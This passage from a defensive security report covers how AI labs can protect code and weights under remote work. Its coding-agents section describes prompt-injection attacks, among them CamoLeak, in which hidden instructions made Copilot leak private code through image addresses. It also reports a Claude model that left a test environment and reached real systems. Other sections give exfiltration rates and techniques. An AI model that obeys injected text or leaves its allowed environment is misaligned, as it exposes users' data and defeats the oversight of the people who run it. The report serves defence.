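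Citrix and watchTowr thought this flaw could only crash a gateway, and Citrix found no effect on the integrity of customers' data. But *New Citrix Netscaler zero-day exploited just days after recent attacks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont saw attackers' malware arrive on patched honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks. Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, suspected that attackers were crashing gateways to speed up their use of CVE-2026-88771. That would explain attacks on machines without the September patch, but it doesn't easily explain malware on machines that had it. Beaumont's observation is therefore a reason to investigate an unexpected restart, even on an up-to-date gateway.

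Citrix customers had another critical flaw to deal with by 12 October, as Jones reports in *CISA calls on Citrix NetScaler customers to patch as new flaws disclosed* (2026). In November Citrix patched 12 more flaws after an AI-assisted review of its code. According to The Hacker News' *Citrix Patches 12 NetScaler and Secure Access Client Flaws, Including Authentication Bypass* (2026), nine were memory errors in the gateway software and its sister product. One of the other three let attackers bypass the login of the console that manages NetScaler devices. The review helps customers in the long run, but attackers can also use AI to search for flaws, and they need to find only one that Citrix has missed.

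The table shows how long attackers had before a fix existed in each state-linked campaign.

| Flaw | First known use | First fix | Time without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse Secure, CVE-2021-22893 | Before 20 April 2021 | 3 May 2021 | At least 13 days |
| Citrix, CVE-2022-27518 | Before 13 December 2022 | 13 December 2022 | Unknown |
| Ivanti, CVE-2023-46805 and CVE-2024-21887 | Early December 2023 | 31 January 2024 | About eight weeks |
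| Ivanti, CVE-2025-0282 | Mid-December 2024 | 8 January 2025 | About three weeks |
| Ivanti, CVE-2025-22457 | Mid-March 2025 | 11 February 2025 | None |
| Citrix, CVE-2026-88772 | Early September 2026 | 27 September 2026 | About three weeks |

Fast patching would have stopped only the fifth of these attacks from the start. It is still necessary, because criminals and less capable states start exploiting a flaw once it is public. Against the first attacker to exploit a new flaw, though, the lab has to depend on limiting what the gateway exposes and what an attacker can reach from it.

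RAND's security level 2 for model weights allows remote access through a VPN. That level is meant to stop a lone professional attacker, who probably couldn't afford to buy a new flaw in Citrix's NetScaler gateway. But attack code for CVE-2026-88771 was available for free the weekend Citrix released the patch, so for a few days such an attacker could have got through an unpatched NetScaler VPN.

### Alternatives to an exposed appliance

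Switching to another company's appliance doesn't solve the problem. SecPod reports that between April and June 2026 attackers also got past gateways from Palo Alto Networks and Check Point to install ransomware. The Palo Alto Networks attack used a forged login cookie, and the Check Point attack got around a certificate check.

A simpler VPN gives attackers less code to attack. WireGuard, an open-source protocol, has a core of about 4,000 lines and does not reply to anyone without an approved key, which makes it hard to find by scanning the internet. In 2024 Norway's national cybersecurity centre recommended that organisations replace VPNs that work through a web login with ones based on IPsec, an older and more standardised protocol. Check Point's flaw was in its handling of an old version of IPsec's key exchange, so organisations that follow this advice also need to disable outdated options.

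A VPN usually puts the laptop on the internal network, where it can try to contact many machines. An identity-aware proxy instead checks the user and the device for each request, then passes the request to one application. A stolen token might therefore open one researcher's workspace but not vCenter. Google built the best-known example, BeyondCorp, after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009. The proxy is still exposed to the internet, and an attacker who can run code on it may be able to reach every application behind it.

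This is one part of zero trust, in which a connection isn't trusted just because it comes through the right network. In its 2021 zero trust design principles, the NCSC tells organisations not to trust any network, including their own, and to base each access decision on the user, the device and the value of the data. With remote attestation, the proxy can refuse a device that can't prove what software it started with.

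With an outbound-only connector, the lab has no public gateway. The connector is a small program on the lab's network that connects out to a broker service, usually run by a cloud company. The researcher's laptop connects to the same service, and the broker joins the two connections. The lab's firewall can then refuse every incoming connection. Azure Virtual Desktop works this way, and several companies sell connectors for other kinds of session.

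A gateway hosted by a cloud company is still exposed, but the company has to defend it. In September 2026, for example, Citrix updated its own cloud services, so its bulletin applied only to customers who ran their own gateways. A provider can patch all of its gateways within hours and monitor them with better tools than an appliance's owner has.

In exchange, the lab has to trust the provider's staff, code and suppliers, and one break-in at the provider may expose many customers. States attack providers for this reason, as in the Storm-0558 operation, which forged login tokens for Microsoft's email service. When each organisation runs its own appliance, attackers have to break into each one separately, although a flaw in a popular product removes much of that advantage.

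In October 2023 attackers stole credentials from Okta, the login provider for Cloudflare, which itself sells remote-access gateways. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed one service token and three service accounts. In November someone used the token to get through Cloudflare's own gateway to its internal wiki and bug tracker, then reached its source code. The intruder looked at 120 of nearly 12,000 repositories and prepared 76 for download. Cloudflare believed a state was responsible.

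Cloudflare credited its access rules and hardware keys with keeping the intruder out of its other systems, which seems fair. But a lab's most valuable training code might fit in a single repository, so a breach that Cloudflare could reasonably call limited might be a disaster for a lab. The forgotten credentials belonged to software rather than people, so they worked without a hardware key. A lab that moves to a zero-trust gateway needs to find every such account and limit where it can connect from.

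Outbound-only connectors are probably the best default for a lab that needs remote work, because they remove the gateway appliance that strangers can probe and the lab must patch quickly. The case for connectors is weaker for the few people who can access the weights. A lab could require those people to work from an office, where their connections don't have to cross a public gateway.

### A second barrier behind the gateway

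Whatever gateway a lab uses, it can plan for an attacker taking control of it. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploiting Citrix CVE-2023-3519 to Implant Webshells* (2023) describes an attack in which such planning worked. In June 2023, intruders used a new NetScaler flaw to put a web shell on a critical infrastructure organisation's gateway. They copied data from the organisation's directory of users and computers, then tried to reach a domain controller, a server that decides who may log in to what. The report indicates that the organisation's network segmentation, the rules on which machines may contact each other, hindered them.

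The barrier didn't prevent the theft of the directory data, because the gateway needed access to the directory. A lab can reduce this risk by giving the gateway an account that can confirm one user's login but can't list all users. The lab can also restrict the gateway to contacting only the broker and the remote workspaces. At MITRE, the attackers reached vCenter directly from the gateway, a route that researchers' sessions wouldn't normally need.

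Single sign-on often weakens the workspace login as a second barrier behind the gateway. To spare people a second login, many gateways pass the user's identity to the workspace, which accepts it without further checks. An attacker who controls the gateway can then impersonate any user. Some NetScaler appliances also act as the SAML login provider, so the attacker can impersonate users on other systems that rely on it. A lab would be safer keeping the login provider on separate machines and having the workspace require a new touch of the security key. The extra touch each morning is a minor inconvenience, and it helps protect the workspace if an attacker takes over the gateway.

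The laptop and the workspace can also encrypt the session between themselves, inside the gateway's encryption, so that the gateway relays data it can't read or change. SSH, the protocol that most remote IDEs use, works this way if the laptop already knows the workspace's public key and the gateway only forwards the connection. Many virtual-desktop and browser-based gateways decrypt the traffic before passing it on, so a lab has to check whether its product does.

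The NSA's 2022 advice to organisations that found signs of APT5 included putting the Citrix gateway behind a VPN or another system that requires a login. The attacker then needs a flaw in each product. This only helps if the two products come from different makers and don't share passwords or administrators. It also leaves the lab with two remote-access systems to maintain. For a group with the budget of RAND's level 4, needing a second flaw mainly adds expense, but its activity while looking for one gives the lab a chance to notice.

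### What an encrypted session reveals

An intelligence service may also watch the connection without breaking into anything, for instance through a hotel's network or a national telephone company. Encryption hides the contents of a session, but an observer can still see the size, timing and destination of each packet. The observer can use these to work out when the researcher works, which gateway the lab uses and roughly what the researcher is doing. Steady small packets suggest typing, while a video or a fast-moving graph on a virtual desktop produces a burst of large ones.

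Packet timing can also reveal information about what a user types. In an ordinary terminal session over SSH, each keystroke travels in its own packet as soon as the user presses the key, and the delay between keystrokes varies with the pair of keys. Song, Wagner and Tian (2001), in *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH*, built a statistical model of these delays and estimated that each pair of keystrokes revealed about one bit of information. They used the model to rank possible passwords by likelihood, which made guessing a password about 50 times faster.

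A factor of 50 helps an attacker guess a short password, but it barely helps with a long random one and doesn't help at all against a hardware key. The method also works less well on ordinary prose or code, because the typist pauses to think, corrects mistakes and accepts editor suggestions. A page of research notes would be very hard to reconstruct from timing alone.

OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, added a defence in October 2023 that hides the timing of keystrokes. While someone is typing, it sends packets at fixed intervals, every 20 milliseconds by default, and it keeps sending fake keystroke packets for a short time after the last real one. The first versions had a mistake that let an observer pick out the real keystrokes, which the developers corrected in July 2024. Remote-desktop products and remote IDEs send keystrokes and edits in their own ways, so a lab shouldn't assume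 they have a similar defence.

AI assistants create a newer leak because they usually send their answers a word or part of a word at a time, and the packet sizes can reveal the length of each piece. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess answers from those lengths. It reconstructed 29 percent of the answers accurately and identified the topic of 55 percent. Several providers have since added padding to hide the lengths. A lab can avoid the problem on hotel networks by running the assistant in the remote workspace, so that the assistant's traffic to the provider starts from the lab's network. If the workspace is a virtual desktop, the laptop receives only pictures of the answer.

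### Recorded sessions and post-quantum encryption

An observer who can't read a session today can store it and try to decrypt it later. At the start of a session, the two ends use a key exchange to agree on a secret key, which encrypts everything else. The usual methods depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. With such a computer, anyone who had recorded the whole session, including the key exchange, could work out the key and decrypt the session. Intelligence officers call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

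An attacker who records encrypted virtual desktop sessions would have no trouble storing them. A session that averages five megabits per second produces about 18 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, or roughly four terabytes in a working year. A consumer hard drive could hold several years of one researcher's sessions. Once decrypted, they would show everything that had been on the researcher's screen, including designs, results and internal chat.

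The harm from decrypting recorded traffic depends on how long the secrets in it stay valuable. In a properly built remote design, the weights never cross this connection, and session tokens expire within hours or days. A training method may give a lab an advantage for a year or two before other labs discover or publish it. Recordings decrypted after two years could still contain methods that competitors lack, but most would have little competitive value after fifteen.

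That wait may have become shorter. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

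Outsiders can check little of the statement, but The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency found the discovery new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. Forecasts about quantum computers are no longer the only reason to replace older key exchanges. A state that found the same weaknesses would have good reason to keep them secret and start decrypting the traffic it had recorded.

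Changing the key exchange is one of the easier measures for a lab. OpenSSH has used a post-quantum method by default since 2022, and since 2025 its default has been based on ML-KEM, one of the new US standards. The default combines the post-quantum method with an older one, so an attacker has to break both. Major browsers do the same for websites that support it. A lab that uses remote IDEs over SSH or in a browser may already have this protection, provided the server's software is recent enough.

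VPN and virtual-desktop products vary more. If a gateway doesn't support the new method, the connection may fall back to an old one without notifying the user. The lab has to check the connection from the laptop to the gateway first, since that part crosses foreign networks, and then any link from the gateway to a workspace in another data centre. The change protects only future sessions, so anything a state recorded before the switch is still protected only by the old encryption.

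## Securing the remote workspace

The researcher's code runs in the remote workspace, behind the gateway. Its credentials have moved there too, along with its packages, which are libraries written by outsiders. An AI project can easily install several hundred packages, and any of them can run commands with the researcher's permissions. A malicious package on a laptop has to get through the gateway to reach the lab's servers, but one in the workspace is already behind it, perhaps one connection away from the clusters that load the weights.

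The lab controls the network around a remote workspace. It can decide which addresses the machine may contact, which systems it may log in to and when to erase it. These rules are hard to enforce on a laptop that people also use for email and travel. Without them, a workspace with open internet access and a folder of saved keys may be more dangerous than the laptop it replaced.

### Confining a workspace

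Researchers often share large servers because AI chips are expensive. If one of them installs malware, it can read any file the others have left open to colleagues, and it can exploit a flaw in the kernel to take over the whole server. Containers don't fully solve this, since they normally share the server's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so malware has to break out of the virtual machine to reach anyone else. GitHub Codespaces gives each workspace its own virtual machine and network, and blocks connections between workspaces. Researchers can undo much of this separation by keeping scripts in a shared network folder, because malware that alters a script there will run on every machine that uses the script.

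OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is an early public account of such an environment at a frontier lab. Researchers connected over a VPN, and their work ran on Microsoft's cloud under Kubernetes, a program that distributes containers across servers. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests itself so that few reach the server's kernel. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The change followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

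Replacing a remote workspace's virtual machine often limits how long malware can stay on it. Google's Cloud Workstations, a managed service, starts each session on a new virtual machine from an image the customer chooses, and deletes the machine when the session ends. By default, it stops a workstation after 20 minutes without activity, or after 12 hours even if it is in use. But Google keeps the user's home directory on a separate disk so that files and settings carry over between sessions. Malware can add one line to a start-up script in that directory and run again in every new session. A lab could rebuild the home directory too, and restore only what the researcher has saved to a repository. Rebuilding doesn't stop malware that finishes its work in minutes. And if the lab builds a malicious package into the image by mistake, the package will be on every researcher's workstation.

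Developers' laptops tend to hold access keys that work for months. A remote workspace can instead request a token when it needs one, and each token can be limited to perhaps an hour and a single repository or storage folder. GitHub issues a new token each time a codespace starts, and by default the token opens only the repository the user is working on. OpenAI's 2024 system protected weights more strictly by requiring several people to approve access to the storage that held them, and the permission expired unless someone renewed it. Malware in the workspace can usually request tokens just as the researcher's own programs do, but because the tokens are short-lived, little of what an attacker steals will still grant access the next day.

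An internal package mirror is a server that keeps the lab's own copies of outside packages. Workspaces install only from the mirror, and the lab controls its contents. One simple rule is a waiting period, during which the mirror excludes newly published versions for a few days. This works because other people install the new version first and find its problems. It may fail against a patient attacker. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, about five weeks after the first affected version came out. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so somebody needs the authority to waive it. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for version pinning, which means a project uses only exact versions the lab has vetted. Every update then needs a review, and with several hundred packages, many of those reviews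 will be shallow.

Egress control matters most once malware is already running. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, the network blocked the research environment from contacting any internet address outside a short approved list. If such a list includes all of GitHub, malware can still upload code to an attacker's account, so the lab needs a proxy that can distinguish its own account from others. Some medical data enclaves also have a person check each file that leaves.

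Malware can also send data out through domain-name look-ups, the requests a computer makes to find a server's address, by hiding the data in the names it looks up. A 20-kilobyte file of training code would fit in roughly 150 look-ups, a normal number for a developer's machine, while a terabyte of weights would need about seven billion. Limiting the number of look-ups can therefore protect weights, but to protect code the lab has to restrict which names a workspace can look up.

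Session logs belong on a separate system, where malware that controls the workspace can't delete them. Cloud Workstations, for example, can send Linux audit records to Google's logging service. The logs are mainly useful after an attack, when the lab has to work out which repositories and tokens the attacker reached. Logs detailed enough for that will contain commands, file names and perhaps pieces of code, so they need nearly as much protection as the workspace.

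The workspace should also have no direct route to the storage that holds weights. A researcher can submit a job to a scheduler, which runs it on the cluster under a separate identity and returns only logs and results. RAND's restricted interfaces for using weights serve the same purpose. The job's code still comes from the workspace, so malware there can alter a training script before the researcher submits it. Many jobs also install packages when they start, so a malicious package can run on the cluster alongside the weights without infecting the workspace. The cluster therefore needs the same mirror and egress rules as the workspace, and a second person should approve jobs that read the most valuable weights. OpenAI designed its 2026 network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service can't, by itself, reach the internet or other internal networks.

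### The TanStack worm in a remote workspace

The TanStack attack of May 2026, which infected two employee devices at OpenAI, is a good test of these measures. The day before, someone submitted a harmless-looking change to TanStack's code. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the project's automated build system ran the submission with more permissions than a stranger's code should have, which let the attacker put malicious files in a cache that later builds reused. When the maintainers next released unrelated changes, the build system loaded those files, and the malware used the project's own publishing rights.

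The malicious packages all came out within six minutes. They were published under TanStack's genuine identity, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), so checking the publisher would not have helped. The malware ran as soon as a developer's machine or a build system installed one of the packages. It collected SSH keys and credentials for GitHub, Amazon's and Google's clouds, Kubernetes and the secrets manager Vault, then sent them out through an encrypted messaging service. It also tried to infect any packages the victim maintained. Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes, but TanStack admitted that this could have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

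The OpenAI repositories from which the attackers took credentials also held the certificates the company uses to sign its apps, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI had to replace the certificates and ask its Mac users to update their apps. After an earlier attack on a package called Axios, the company had begun introducing a waiting period for new packages. This would have prevented the download of the malicious package, but OpenAI had not yet applied it to the two devices involved.

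That delay is a good argument for remote workspaces. A lab that builds every workspace from one image can change a setting in the image and, if it forces a rebuild overnight, have the change on every machine by morning. Without the waiting period or the other measures, moving the two employees to workspaces would have achieved little.

A related theft followed a week later. Attackers had hacked a developer of Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, after the TanStack attack, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension*. On 18 May they published a malicious version of the extension. It was available for 18 minutes, Security Boulevard (2026) reports, and in that time it infected a GitHub employee's device. GitHub detected the intrusion the same day. The attackers claimed to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories,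 which GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) describes as broadly consistent with its own findings.

When VS Code is connected to a remote workspace, it runs some extensions on the laptop and others in the workspace. An extension that works on project files, such as Nx Console, would normally run in the workspace. The malware looked for vaults from the password manager 1Password, and from there it could not have reached those on the laptop. It would still have found any GitHub credentials in the workspace. If the employee's token had given access to only one repository, the attackers could have copied only that one instead of thousands, although GitHub could have restricted the token in the same way on a laptop.

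The table compares how the malware from both attacks would have fared in three set-ups.

| What the malware needed | Ordinary laptop | Workspace set up like a laptop | Hardened workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to run | Installs as a new package or an automatic extension update | The same | The waiting period blocks it, unless someone waives the rule |
| Cloud credentials | Finds whatever the developer saved | Finds the same, and may be closer to the systems they open | Gets tokens that soon expire and open little |
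| A password vault | Can attack it | The vault stays on the laptop | The vault stays on the laptop |
| Internal repositories | Can copy all that the account can read | The same | Can copy the one in use |
| A way to send data out | Open internet | Open internet | Only through an approved service |
| A way to spread | Can publish the victim's packages | The same | Finds no publishing rights |

A lab can get part of what the last column describes while developers keep working on laptops. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) advises high-security organisations to turn off automatic extension updates and allow only approved developer tools. A lab can do both on managed laptops, but developers with administrator rights can usually reverse these settings. Restricting where data can go is harder on a laptop, because developers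 need it to reach the open internet for other things.

Noisy attackers carried out both thefts, taking whatever they could find. States also use this method. A North Korean group was behind the attack on Axios, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). An intelligence service that wanted one lab's training code would have no reason to release a worm that strangers notice in 20 minutes. It could plant code that stays inactive until it detects that lab's network, and a waiting period would then offer much less protection.

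### From the workspace back to the laptop

A compromised workspace can also attack the laptop connected to it. Microsoft warns users of Remote-SSH, the VS Code extension that connects the editor to a remote machine, to connect only to machines they trust, because a compromised one could run code on the laptop. The editor runs partly on the laptop and partly in the workspace, so an extension in the workspace can open a terminal on the laptop and type a command into it.

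SSH agent forwarding carries a similar risk. It lets programs in the workspace use SSH keys that stay on the laptop, so developers can fetch code without copying a key to the workspace. The OpenSSH manual warns that anyone with administrator control of the remote machine can use the forwarded connection to log in elsewhere as the user, though they can't copy the keys. A hardware key that requires a touch for each use makes such logins harder to hide.

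With drive redirection, malware on a virtual desktop can read the laptop's files directly and may be able to put a program in its start-up folder. A shared clipboard alone has also let a server plant files on a laptop. In 2019 the security company Check Point demonstrated an attack in which a user copied a file from a malicious Windows server and pasted it on the laptop. The server added extra files to the transfer and chose where on the laptop to put them. Microsoft at first called the finding valid but not serious enough to fix. It released a patch later that year, after Check Point showed that the flaw also affected Microsoft's own virtual-machine software, and had to correct the patch in 2020.

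An attacker who gets onto the laptop this way can reach the researcher's email and any other workspace the researcher opens, including more sensitive ones. Browse-down designs are vulnerable to this because people connect to risky machines from a trusted device, and the designs rely on that device staying clean. A desktop remote IDE is therefore a poor choice for a workspace that runs unfamiliar code. A browser-based IDE is safer because the browser's sandbox keeps web pages from running programs on the laptop. Pixel streaming without redirection is probably safest, since the attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the program that decodes the picture.

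### Coding agents

An AI coding agent reads files, changes them and runs commands until it has finished a task. When a researcher starts one in the workspace's terminal, it normally runs under the researcher's account and can use every file, token and network connection the researcher can. It also reads text written by strangers, such as web pages, bug reports and comments in packages. This text may contain instructions that the model follows as though they came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection.

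Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot assistant that exposed private source code. An attacker hid instructions in a proposed code change. When a developer asked Copilot about the change, it searched the developer's private repositories and spelled out what it found as a series of image addresses. The developer's browser then loaded the images, which revealed the text to the attacker. The requests went through GitHub's own image server, so an egress allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped them.

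Attackers also look for agents' settings. The malicious Nx Console extension searched for the configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and disguised its command as routine set-up for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other tools. An agent's settings can include access keys and a list of commands the agent may run without asking. Malware that can edit these settings might get the agent to run malicious commands later, which would be logged under the agent's name and so be unlikely to look suspicious.

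A lab can reduce these risks by giving each agent its own virtual machine and an account that can access only one repository and can't publish packages or read weights. A person can then review the agent's changes before they reach the main code. This is less convenient than letting the agent use the researcher's account, because someone has to grant access for each new task.

An agent may also exceed its permissions without any attacker. Anthropic's index of security posts, *Security*, includes a July 2026 report on three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* argues that an agent drifting from what its user wants looks the same as an insider attack. It cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.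 An agent can copy a repository in seconds, so the lab needs controls that can stop it automatically.

At ISL4, RAND bars developers who work with sensitive insights from using cloud coding assistants that must communicate with an outside vendor. These assistants send the vendor the code they are working on, often with related files. The lab then depends on the vendor's security and on how long the vendor keeps the data, and a frontier lab's vendor may also be its competitor.

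A frontier lab can follow the rule more easily than most companies because it has its own models. But the rule's heading bans "nonlocal" assistants, while the explanation refers only to third-party vendors, so it is unclear whether a lab may run its own assistant on servers it rents from a cloud company. A lab that reads the rule cautiously would keep the assistant on the same isolated network as the code.

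The rule also removes a way for attackers to steal files. If an egress list allows an outside AI provider's address, malware can upload files to the attacker's own account there, and the traffic will look like ordinary use of the assistant.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access to the codebase may show people material from projects they have no permission to see. The assistant should search with the permissions of the person asking, even though this makes its answers less complete.

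### Chat, documents and business software

Even if a lab keeps all its code in hardened workspaces, its staff still use chat, shared documents, a sales database and a payroll system, usually in an ordinary browser. Other companies run most of these services. If someone breaks into one of those companies, the stolen data leaves from its servers without passing through the lab's egress controls.

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. The agents exploited flaws in third-party business software, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, reports that this took them less than 12 hours. They reached information including meeting transcripts,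 salaries, job offers and workplace chat messages from Slack.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to information connected with IT, sales and human resources, and did not affect users' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws and accused Cathedral of exaggerating what they meant for national security.

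Both accounts come from companies with something to gain, and neither company has published enough for outsiders to settle the dispute. They agree that the agents got in and reached internal information. If Anthropic is right about how far the agents got, the separation between its business systems and its code worked. This is less reassuring for algorithmic insights, because people discuss unfinished ideas in chat and in transcribed meetings. An intelligence service could also use information about salaries and job offers to choose which employees to approach.

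Outside applications often hold tokens that let them read a company's chat or documents at any time, without a person logging in. In April 2026, the cloud company Vercel disclosed that attackers had entered its internal systems through Context.ai, an outside tool that one employee used, according to SiliconANGLE. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called such connections an enormous problem for everyone, Crónica Viva reports. A lab can keep a list of every connected application, remove those nobody needs and give the rest as little access as possible.

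It could also run separate chat and document systems for research on its own servers and allow access only from a workspace. Researchers would then have to stop discussing experiments on their phones. RAND also asks for this at ISL4, where staff may not store or share insights through any mobile messaging service, even one with end-to-end encryption.

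## What can leave through the screen

Even when a lab has turned off clipboard and drive redirection and restricted where the remote workspace may send data, a researcher can still photograph the screen with a phone. Anything the workspace can read can leave through the display, because a program there can show it on the screen.

A person can read or photograph what the screen shows. A program can also display a file as a series of patterns that people can't read, and a machine at the other end can record them and rebuild the file. How much a thief can take this way depends largely on the transfer speed.

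### The capacity of a screen

A simple formula gives the number of bits a display can carry each second:

capacity = usable pixels × reliable bits per pixel × distinct frames per second − losses

A full high-definition screen has 1920 by 1080 pixels, or about 2.07 million. Fewer are usable if the data appears in a small window. Each pixel has 24 bits of colour, but only some of them reach the other end unchanged. A monitor can show 60 frames a second, but the number of distinct frames that arrive intact may be far lower. Error correction, repeated frames and any further damage from compression also reduce the amount of data that gets through.

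Compression usually reduces the capacity most, because remote-desktop software saves bandwidth by discarding detail that people don't notice. *Exfiltration by encoding data in pixel colour values* (Monie, 2017) describes this effect on PTP-RAT, a demonstration tool Monie wrote at the security company Pen Test Partners. In theory, one full high-definition picture could carry about six megabytes. Over RDP, the colour values shifted by up to six steps out of 255, an invisible change that corrupted the data. Monie estimated that about 15 bits per pixel might survive on a good connection, but he used three to be safe and copied a three-megabyte file over RDP in a few seconds.

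Wei (2022), in *CyberEye*, tested a slower tool on Citrix, with the server about 2,000 kilometres from the laptop. A file of about five megabytes took 1,797 seconds, or about half an hour, at a rate of 23 kilobits per second. The formula gives the same result. Each picture used about 230,000 pixels, a ninth of a full high-definition screen, with 25 pixels for each bit. At five pictures a second, with everything sent twice, the capacity is 230,400 ÷ 25 × 5 ÷ 2, or 23,040 bits per second. The low rate therefore comes from Wei's cautious settings, and a lab shouldn't treat it as the most a Citrix session can carry. Wei reports that the method also worked on several other virtual desktops.

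The session's bandwidth sets a firmer limit, because data displayed in this way looks random and hardly compresses. If a lab caps a session at five megabits per second, data can't leave through the screen any faster than that.

### Measured rates

Ian Latter, an Australian security researcher, demonstrated an early tool of this kind, ThruGlassXfer, in 2014. Hakin9's *Through Glass Transfer (TGXf)* quotes his statement that any file a user can read can leave through the screen. He accepted that defenders could defeat his demonstration, but did not foresee a fix for the general weakness. By December 2014 he had a version that recorded the monitor's video signal at 30 full high-definition frames a second. A security manager at a large company said in The Register's *Your data* that the tool left no traces for investigators to analyse.

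Latter presented measured rates the following year. Duo's *You Built a Better Mousetrap?* gives them as 1.3 megabits per second with $120 of recording equipment, 4.7 with $150 and 12.1 with a $1,500 recorder. The highest rate is about 130 gigabytes a day. The equipment recorded a monitor's video feed, so a remote session that alters colours before they reach the monitor would probably lower the rates.

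Phone cameras have improved since then. Tom's Hardware's *Streaming QR codes at 60 FPS achieves nearly 190 KB/s data rate* reports that a developer sent data between two phones at about 1.0 megabits per second with the phones held by hand and 1.5 with both fixed in place. PetaPixel's *LiveDrop Wirelessly Moves Data Using Dynamic QR Codes and Cameras* (2025) reports that a company called LiveDrop was testing screen-to-camera transfers at up to six megabits per second. These figures are for a camera reading a nearby screen, with no remote desktop in between.

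Mandiant measured a much lower rate when it tested remote browser isolation, which runs a web browser on a distant server and shows the user only pictures of the pages. Techzine reports a rate of 438 bytes per second, which was low mostly because each request took about five seconds.

The table applies these rates to 50 megabytes of code (half of the earlier example repository) and to a terabyte of weights. It also includes three calculated cases. One assumes one clean picture a second from a full high-definition screen. At PTP-RAT's three bits per pixel, each picture carries 0.78 megabytes.

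| Case | Rate | 50 MB of code | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, through an isolated browser | 3.5 kbit/s | 32 hours | 72 years |
| Wei, over Citrix | 23 kbit/s | 5 hours | 11 years |
| Calculated | 100 kbit/s | 67 minutes | 2.5 years |
| Calculated | 1 Mbit/s | 7 minutes | 3 months |
| Two phones, fixed in place | 1.5 Mbit/s | 4.5 minutes | 2 months |
| Latter, with $150 of equipment | 4.7 Mbit/s | 85 seconds | 20 days |
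| Calculated, three bits per pixel and one picture a second | 6.2 Mbit/s | 64 seconds | 15 days |
| Latter, with the $1,500 recorder | 12.1 Mbit/s | 33 seconds | 8 days |

Even at the lowest rate, a thief could copy out the code within a day and a half. Weights are safer, but not as safe as the last column suggests, because a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models often store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND notes that versions reduced to four bits still perform decently. A four-bit copy of this model would be 250 gigabytes and take under four days to transfer at 6.2 megabits per second. RAND adds that, because many models are built from partly separate "experts", even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. An attacker with several sessions could also split the copying among them.

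Screen-only access therefore slows the theft of weights that the session can read, but doesn't prevent it by itself. A lab also can't rely on keeping the program needed for the theft out of the workspace, because Latter showed that a user can enter a program through the keyboard alone, and a development machine is meant to run whatever its user writes. The developer of the phone-to-phone tool built it with Claude Code, which suggests that building such a tool no longer takes much specialist skill.

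### RAND's three interfaces to the weights

It is safer to prevent sessions from reading the weights at all. From level 3, RAND would deny even authorised staff direct read access to any copy. They could use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three ways to provide such access.

#### Reviewed functions

The lab's security team can approve a small set of functions that are hard to misuse. For a public product, one function accepts text and returns the model's answer. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers get two more. The first takes the numerical form of some text, runs it through the model and returns the final layer's output. The second takes a gradient, which describes how that output should change, and returns the corresponding gradient for the input. A virtual desktop connected to these functions can show their results but not the weights.

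The review has to be strict, because a function that returns one weight per request can look harmless, yet a user can call it until it has returned them all. RAND also warns against letting users run the model with any scoring formula they like, since an engineer could choose formulas whose scores reveal the weights.

#### Limited output

Some research needs more freedom than a fixed set of functions allows. In RAND's second arrangement, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns results very slowly. Uploads have their own input-only connection. RAND's example limit on output is 400 kilobytes an hour, which is about 890 bits per second. The RAND report puts it at about 100 bits per second, probably because of a mix-up between bits and bytes.

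RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. Total output should stay below a figure such as 1 percent of the weights' size per year. These examples don't fit together well for a one-terabyte model:

| Output allowed | Total per year | Share of one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the weights | 10 GB | 1 percent |
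| 400 KB an hour, without a break | 3.5 GB | 0.35 percent |
| One researcher's full quota | 12 GB | 1.2 percent |
| Fifty researchers' full quotas | 600 GB | 60 percent |

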